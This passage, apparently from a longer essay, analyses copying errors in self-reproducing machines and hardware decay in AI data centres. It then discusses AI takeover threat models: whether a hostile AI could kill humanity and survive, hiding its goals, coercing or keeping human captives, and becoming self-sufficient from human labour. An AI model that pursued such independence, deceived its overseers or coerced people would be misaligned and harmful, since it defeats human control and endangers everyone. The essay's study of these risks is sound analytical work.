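| 0.1% | 2,300 | 11,500 |
| 0.01% | 23,000 | 115,000 |

In the last row, the probes could cross the galaxy before they failed. A lunar industry would need far fewer generations. If every factory kept copying through ten doublings, the average factory would be five generations from the seed. At a loss of 5 percent per generation, it would have 77 percent of the seed's ability.

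### Would anyone build a better probe?

Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe whose copies never got worse, but he argues that they would have no reason to. Greater accuracy means rejecting more parts and building more testing equipment, so each copy takes longer to make. The designers, whose lifespans he puts at a few thousand years at most, would also die before the probes reached distant stars. They would therefore choose a faster, less accurate probe, and each civilization would explore only a small sphere around its home.

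But careless copying slows a line of probes over the generations. Suppose that copying accurately enough to prevent this decline took 10 percent longer, or 550 years instead of 500. In Kowald's model, the careless probe's copying time passes 550 years in the third generation. By the fifth generation, about 5,300 years after the start and 25 light-years from home, the careful line is ahead. If accuracy added only 2 percent, the careful line would be ahead by the second generation, after about 2,000 years. If it added 50 percent, the careful line would be behind for about 17,500 years, and designers who wanted early results might well prefer the careless probe.

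Kowald's conclusion therefore depends on how much must be sacrificed for accuracy, which he shows only as a sketched curve without numbers. Like Sagan and Newman's explanation, it also fails if there was even one exception, such as a civilization that wanted to reach distant stars however long it took. His argument shows that mechanical decline could limit the spread of probes, but it is weak evidence that this has happened.

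Ellery answers Kowald by proposing error-correcting codes, which he says can make copying as accurate as the designers want. This does not address Kowald's argument, which is about machinery. Kowald explicitly assumes that the software stays perfect.

### When mechanical errors stop growing

Mechanical errors don't have to accumulate. Let x be the error in a machine's tools, c the fraction of that error that it passes on to its offspring's tools, and ε the new error that each generation adds. The error in the next generation is

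cx + ε.

Suppose each generation starts with the previous generation's error multiplied by c and adds a new error, ε. If c is below 1, the total error settles at ε/(1 − c). If c is 1 or more, it keeps growing. For example, if ε is 2 micrometers and the first tools are perfect, the total error after 45 generations is about 1.4 millimeters when c is 1.1 and 90 micrometers when c is 1. When c is 0.5, it never exceeds 4 micrometers.

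Stored designs help because a machine builds its offspring to the dimensions in the instructions instead of measuring its own worn parts. It can also use the same instructions to replace its lathe before it starts on a copy. But neither step is enough if the machine's ruler is wrong, because every part will be wrong by the same proportion.

A new machine can calibrate its ruler against a physical standard instead of its parent's ruler. For example, a laser tuned to a particular spectral line of iodine has almost exactly the same wavelength wherever anyone builds it. Machinists can also make a flat surface without a flat tool. They rub three plates together in pairs and scrape off the high spots, and the plates fit in every pairing only when all three are flat. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026), a blog article, likewise proposes measurement, feedback and testing to correct physical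 errors, and codes to correct errors in information.

Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy (2011), in *The von Neumann threshold of self-reproducing systems*, give each machine a "generation rank", which roughly measures how far its line of descendants can continue. They prove that in most cases offspring have a lower rank than their parents, so the line eventually ends. A machine avoids this decline if and only if its rank meets a certain threshold. They use this threshold to derive the minimum amount of information needed to specify such a machine.

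They also simulated a robot arm with two joints that assembles another arm from ready-made components. The arm's geometry can magnify small errors. An error of 0.1 degrees at the shoulder, for example, moves the end of a one-meter arm by 1.7 millimeters. In the simulation, the errors grew from one generation to the next until the arms could no longer build working copies. When the researchers added sensors and let each arm correct its position, the decline stopped.

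This supports the view that feedback can keep c below 1, but only for assembly. The simulated arm worked in a plane and did not make its own components or sensors. A complete factory would also have to build its measuring equipment, which includes some of the most precise parts it would need.

Marinko (2026), a metallurgist who doubts that self-reproducing probes are practical, makes a similar point in *What the Comments Taught Me*. A reader had argued that people went from stone tools to machines that made more accurate machines, so a factory could do the same. Marinko replies that each step relied on existing knowledge and infrastructure, and on a planet with water, air and concentrated ores. History shows that crude tools can lead to precise ones, but not that a small isolated factory could repeat the process.

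A bearing can also be exactly the right size and still fail early. Marinko notes that a single speck of oxide a micrometer wide can start a crack in it. To find such defects, a factory would have to test the steel itself, for example by running sample bearings until they broke.

### The cost of throwing away bad copies

Machines can also prevent decline by inspecting each copy and scrapping those that fail. If a fraction q of copies pass, the building rate falls from b to qb, and the growth rate becomes

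g = qb − d.

The table assumes that each machine builds one copy a year (b = 1), that a tenth of the machines wear out each year (d = 0.1), and that nobody salvages parts from the rejects.

| Copies that pass | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 9 months |
| 80% | 0.70 | 12 months |
| 50% | 0.40 | 21 months |
| 20% | 0.10 | 7 years |
| 10% | 0 | never |

A fast-growing population can therefore keep growing while rejecting a fifth of its copies, or even half. If b were only 0.12, the population would grow slowly to begin with and would start to shrink once more than a sixth of its copies failed.

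Scrapping whole machines becomes impractical as they get larger. If a machine has n parts, each defective with probability u, the chance that none is defective is about e^(−nu). With one defect per million parts, 90 percent of machines with 100,000 parts are perfect, compared with 37 percent of machines with a million parts and about one in 22,000 with ten million. The population can keep growing only if

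n < ln(b/d)/u.

This has the same form as Eigen's threshold, with b/d in place of σ. For the population in the table, the limit is 2.3 million parts.

Freitas and Merkle designed a molecular assembler, a hypothetical microscopic machine that builds copies of itself from molecules. In their design, the whole assembler is discarded after a single error. They identify the error rate as perhaps the most significant limit on making it larger. A bigger assembler takes in more molecules, so it is more likely to pick up an impurity, and at some size radiation damage becomes almost certain. It would then need a more complex intake that could tolerate impurities, and ways to detect and correct errors.

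Larger machines can avoid most of the waste by testing parts before assembly. A factory with a million parts and one defect per million would then discard about one part per copy, whereas discarding every defective machine would waste nearly two-thirds of its output. Inspecting the parts would take much more work than replacing the rejected ones. The gauges used for inspection also have to stay accurate, because if they drifted along with the machine tools, worse parts would pass in each generation. According to Ellery, the interstellar probe that Freitas designed in 1980 has separate verification testers in its 450-tonne factory.

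### Whether the surviving errors would lead to evolution

For machines to evolve, some errors must survive inspection, pass to later generations, and affect how many copies the machines make. Errors in the instructions are the most likely to do this, because every descendant inherits them. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explains that a mutation in the stored description of von Neumann's machine passes to its offspring. An error in the builder's work disappears when a later generation makes the part correctly.

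Most random changes to an engineered design would break it, while living things tolerate errors better. Ellery and Eiben put copying errors in human DNA at about one in 100 million letters, or some 30 in a genome of 3 billion, and most have little effect. They suggest that engineers might design machines in which every mutation stopped reproduction. They cite experiments with Avida, software in which small programs copy themselves and mutate. Some of these programs could reproduce but had no mutations that let them evolve.

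A simple mutation could start a harmful kind of evolution. Suppose it made a machine skip inspections that took up 5 percent of its building time. The machine's b would rise from 1 to 1.05. If its faults did not yet slow it down, after 20 years of unrestricted growth it would have 2.7 times as many descendants as a machine that kept inspecting. Selection would at first favor machines that skip inspections, and later errors could spread more easily. The instructions that control inspection therefore need the strongest protection.

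Ellery and Eiben propose further safeguards for lunar factories. A counter could stop the copying after a set number of generations, and the factories could depend on sodium and chlorine from Earth, which people could withhold. A mutation might disable the counter, but it could not supply the missing chlorine. Relying on these imports deliberately gives up some closure, and it would not work as a safeguard on Mars, where salt is available.

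Ellery has changed his view of how well codes would work. In 2019, he and Eiben wrote that growing populations of machines seemed bound to diverge, and that error correction might only slow evolution. In 2022, Ellery wrote that codes could prevent it to any desired degree. The later claim is reasonable for random errors in stored instructions, because a checksum rarely misses one, but it does not cover faulty checkers or deliberate changes.

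Ellery also considers evolution unlikely because probes could fill the galaxy in only 24 generations. That is how many generations it would take to produce enough probes if each made two copies, but it leaves out the distance they must travel. His probes initially fly about ten light-years at a time, and crossing a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide in steps of that length would take about 10,000 generations. Mutations would therefore have far more generations to accumulate than he allows.

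In a model by Forgan (2019), some probes evolve to prey on others. The numbers of predators and prey rise and fall before settling down, and many prey survive. Even this kind of evolution would therefore not explain why the solar system seems to contain no probes. The model assumes that predators arise, so it gives no evidence of how likely that is.

Hein and Baxter describe a more deliberate kind of change, in which a machine builds a successor able to prove more theorems than itself. The mathematician John Myhill proved that this is possible and that the successor can do the same in turn. His proof shows that decline is not logically necessary, but it does not apply to the accuracy of physical tools.

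Marinko sees a basic choice between precision and evolution. Life can reproduce with large errors because most offspring can die and no specific result is required. A probe that has to build particular equipment within decades cannot reproduce this way. If its designers accepted mostly failed copies and very long timescales, he argues, they would in effect be seeding a biosphere and could no longer predict what it would become.

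## Autonomous systems that must last without their makers

An AI data center makes none of its own parts, so its matter closure is zero. If deliveries of new hardware stopped, the number of working chips could only fall. If a site loses a fraction p of its chips each year, the fraction still working after t years is

(1 − p)^t.

| Annual loss | Half left after | A tenth left after | A hundredth left after |
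|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 45 years | 90 years |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 22 years | 44 years |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 10 years | 21 years |

The failure rates reported earlier run from one chip replaced per 220 years of operation to several percent a month, well outside this range at both ends.

The table also assumes that old chips fail no more often than new ones, which is probably too generous. AI Impacts, a research group, puts the life of an AI chip at about five to seven years. If chips last six years on average and fail at random, 8 percent still work after 15 years. If they fail through wear (β = 3 in the Weibull law), about one in 70,000 still works after that time.

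A working chip also needs a working server around it. Suppose each server needs its chips, its power supply and its fans, and each of the three has a 10 percent chance of failing in any year. After five years, all three still work in 21 percent of the servers. If a robot could swap working parts between failed servers, 59 percent would be running.

### What stops before the chips do

Power and cooling would probably fail long before most of the chips. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so they overheat and shut down within minutes if the pumps and fans stop. Pump and fan bearings wear out, filters clog, and many sites also need a steady supply of water.

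If the public grid fails, batteries usually carry a data center for a few minutes until diesel generators start. Most sites store only enough fuel for a few days. A liter of diesel yields about 4 kilowatt-hours, so a 100-megawatt site burns around 600,000 liters a day. A year's supply would be about 220 million liters, or two-thirds of the cargo of a very large oil tanker. At 1 percent of full power, a year's supply would fit in an Olympic swimming pool. But the fuel would slowly spoil, and the generators would need fresh oil and filters every few hundred hours.

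Solar panels last for decades and need no fuel, but the batteries that store power for the night and the inverters that convert the current typically last 10 to 15 years. A site could do without the batteries by running only in daylight.

Spare hardware helps most if it stays switched off. Suppose a site has 10,000 servers but needs only 1,000, and running servers fail at 10 percent a year. If it runs all of them, it drops below 1,000 after 22 years. If it runs 1,000 and stores the other 9,000 as replacements, it can keep 1,000 running for about 85 years if stored servers never fail, or 61 if they fail at a tenth of the rate of running ones. But something has to install each spare, and the site also needs spare pumps and inverters.

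Lighter use also makes hardware last longer. If running the chips cooler and at lower current cut annual losses from 20 to 5 percent, it would take more than four times as long for half the hardware to fail. A site could instead run its chips for a quarter of each day. If they aged only while running, they would last four times as long but do no more computing in total. The repeated heating and cooling would also strain their solder joints.

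### The argument that AI would need people

These limits are the basis of an argument about whether a hostile AI could kill everyone and keep running. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second. AI Impacts replies that an AI that did this would probably destroy itself too, because people run the power plants, make the replacement parts and manufacture the chips. Only a few companies can do each step of chip-making, and much of what their engineers know is not written down.

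An AI might work out how to do all this itself, but it could not be sure without trying. AI Impacts argues that people would notice an AI practicing chip manufacture or running its own grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. The AI could also persuade or force people to do the work, but it would need many specialists around the world to cooperate.

AI Impacts acknowledges that the argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals. An AI that did not care about its own survival might kill people anyway. A commenter on the post objected that it overstates the obstacles because it does not address how an AI would try to overcome them.

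A 2025 study by the think tank RAND likewise found that an AI would have to be able to operate without human maintainers to cause human extinction through nuclear war, pandemics or deliberate heating of the climate, according to The Sociable. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues in response that an AI that had taken control would be in no hurry, since it could have billions of years to carry out its plans. It could wait that long only if people or machines kept its hardware running, and in a cut-off data center it would have years at most.

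Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, points out that physical labor gives people bargaining power, and that they might delay AI's independence to keep it. He warns that such a delay could entrench a conflict with AI systems designed to preserve themselves. He also lists 21 technologies that AI would need to sustain itself, including self-repair, spare parts and energy supply, and concludes that complete independence could take more than a century at current levels of technology. This estimate is weak evidence, because he got the difficulty ratings from language models, using a scale that defined the hardest level as problems that may take over a century.

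### What counts as self-sufficient

The dependence argument no longer applies once machines can run the whole supply chain. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, proposes this point as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence" in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026). Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems, together with their chips, factories, power plants and robots, that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

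Such a population would first have to maintain and replace everything it runs on. To grow, it could start by making its software more efficient, but it would eventually have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers and chips, and build data centers and power stations. It would also have to find new materials when old sources ran short, cope with its own heat and pollution, and protect itself against disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

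Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency depends on both how capable the AI is and what people have built. An AI that could run a power plant would not be self-sufficient if people still ran all the power plants. Cotra considers this an advantage of the definition. She expects companies to automate the chip supply chain within a couple of years of AI becoming able to do the work, and she thinks any large disagreement about this is an important one about the future of AI.

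In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra separates three stages for any industry:

- At adequacy, machines can produce something without people, however little.
- At parity, removing the machines would slow the industry more than removing the people.
- At supremacy, removing the people would increase output.

Self-sufficiency requires more than adequacy in making AI hardware. Suppose that each year a population of AI systems loses 10 percent of its chips and makes new ones equal to only 2 percent of the original stock. The industry has reached adequacy, but the stock shrinks to a fifth of its original size, where the new chips just replace the losses. If chip production falls as the population shrinks, the decline continues. In the notation of the growth equation, adequacy means only that b is above zero, while self-sufficiency requires b to be at least as large as d.

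### When machines could do without people

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee explain why their forecasts for a self-sufficient AI population are so far apart. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. She means that if a plague killed all humans in early 2036, the machines could probably survive and keep growing for centuries. Lee gives less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, a median of 50 years, and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

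Cotra and Lee disagree most about robots. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are not very useful yet mainly because the AI that controls them is not good enough, and that this AI is improving quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from ready. Robot hands lack the fine touch of human ones, and a robot that costs a million dollars and needs repairs every few days can't replace a worker whose body lasts for decades. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, easily repaired robots. He gives the example of Starship's small delivery robots, which seemed to work well six years earlier but are still not everywhere.

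Robots that break down often can still be useful for maintenance if each repair takes little work. If a robot fails once a week and each repair takes one robot-day, including making the new part, robots spend 1/7, or 14 percent, of their time on repairing one another. If each repair takes seven robot-days, they do nothing else. The work per repair therefore matters as much as how often robots fail, which supports Lee's emphasis on repairability.

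Production of humanoid robots could grow quickly if demand were strong. Cotra estimates that companies make thousands or tens of thousands a year. If they made 10,000 in the first year and doubled output annually, they would have made about 20 million by the end of the eleventh year. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, look instead at comparable products, the time it takes to build factories, and the supply of components. A shortage of components or factories could interrupt the doubling for years, so the doubling calculation gives only a rough idea of what is possible.

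Workers' knowledge may be as hard to replace as their labor. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this kind of expertise, and that more capable AI might recover the rest by trial and error.

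A stockpile could bridge part of the gap. If the AI systems lost 10 percent of their chips a year and took 20 years to restart production, 12 percent of the chips would remain. That might be enough if managing the work needed only a small part of the original computing power. But the chips would be useless without robots able to do the work, and both would need electricity throughout. Stockpiles therefore help an AI that already has capable robots and lacks only a few skills or products.

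AI systems could also rely on people for a long time without obeying them. Cotra describes a weaker milestone, in which people wearing head-mounted cameras follow an AI's instructions through earpieces. They would need no expertise because the AI would supply it. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he doubts that people would put up with it. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill similarly describe AI-directed human labor as the first phase of rapid industrial growth, before machines that can reproduce without people.

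The number of people needed to sustain AI systems is very uncertain. Cotra guesses that today's systems need tens of millions, and imagines that thousands might eventually be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks thousands is far too few because the remaining jobs are scattered. A mine in Chile would need someone in Chile even if robots did 99 percent of the work. Both accept that nobody has mapped the supply chain well enough to know the present figure. If the number fell to thousands, an AI might need only a small group of allies or captives. It would still have a reason to keep some people alive, but its dependence on them would give humanity as a whole little bargaining power.

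### The claim that goals could last for millions of years

A population of machines that could replace its own hardware might also preserve its goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that advanced AI would make it technologically feasible to perfectly store a detailed description of almost any values, and to build institutions that would probably pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They do not claim that this will happen.

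Formation Research, which studies how to prevent such lock-in, accepts the error-correction part of the argument and notes that nobody has worked on it explicitly since. The full argument depends on several premises.

| Premise | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Error correction and separate copies keep the description of the values intact | Hardware |
| Worn-out hardware is always replaced | Hardware |
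| New machines act on the description as the old ones did | Control |
| No rival defeats the institution | Control |
| No disaster destroys every copy | Outside shocks |

Keeping copies at several sites can preserve data for a very long time if new storage equipment can be made. Suppose ten sites each hold a copy, and each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of being lost in any year. If the surviving sites restore every lost copy at the end of each year, the chance of losing all ten is 1 in 10²⁰ per year, or about one in 100 million over a trillion years. If nobody can make new storage equipment, the last copy is lost after about 290 years on average.

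Replacement therefore carries most of the weight. Chips that last six years would need replacing about 170,000 times in a million years, by an industry that must itself survive. If that industry has a constant chance h of collapsing for good each year, it follows the same exponential law as parts that fail at random, and the chance that it lasts T years is

e^(−hT).

For a 90 percent chance of lasting a million years, the yearly chance of collapse, h, must be no more than about one in ten million. For a trillion years, it must be no more than about one in ten trillion. No test could directly establish a risk this low. If an industry ran for 50 years without collapsing, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that h was below 6 percent. Evidence for a much lower risk has to come from the design, especially from whether separate sites could rebuild one another.

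The same formula applies to outside shocks. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs strikes roughly once in 100 million years, so an institution confined to Earth would have about a 1 percent chance of facing such an impact over a million years. To last a trillion years, some 200 times as long as the Sun will keep shining as it does now, the institution would have to move to other stars. Sites around several stars would protect it well against natural disasters, but Finnveden and colleagues allow that worldwide catastrophes or intelligent action could still end the stability.

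The premises about control are harder to test. Matching checksums do not guarantee that later machines will act on the stored values as intended. *The convergent dynamic we missed*, a forum post, argues that replacing hardware in itself causes change. An AI must keep producing new parts as old ones wear out, and over time parts that happen to promote their own survival and spread will become more common, whatever the AI's original goals. One commenter replies that many copies of an AI could continually check one another's software and shut down any copy that had changed.

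The reply is convincing for the software, where every copy can compare every bit, but less so for factories and robots, which cannot be compared this way and have to change as materials run out and conditions shift. Selection could still act on any change the checks do not cover. How much this would matter is unknown, because the post describes a mechanism without estimating its speed.

A rival who found one flaw in the software could use it to attack every identical site. Making the sites different would reduce this risk but make it harder to check that they all still had the same goals.

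*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) includes value lock-in among the challenges that could arise when AI compresses a century of technological progress into a few years. An institution could lock in its goals before machines become self-sufficient, because people could maintain its hardware at first. During that time, the institution would depend on its human workers, who could refuse to replace the chips.
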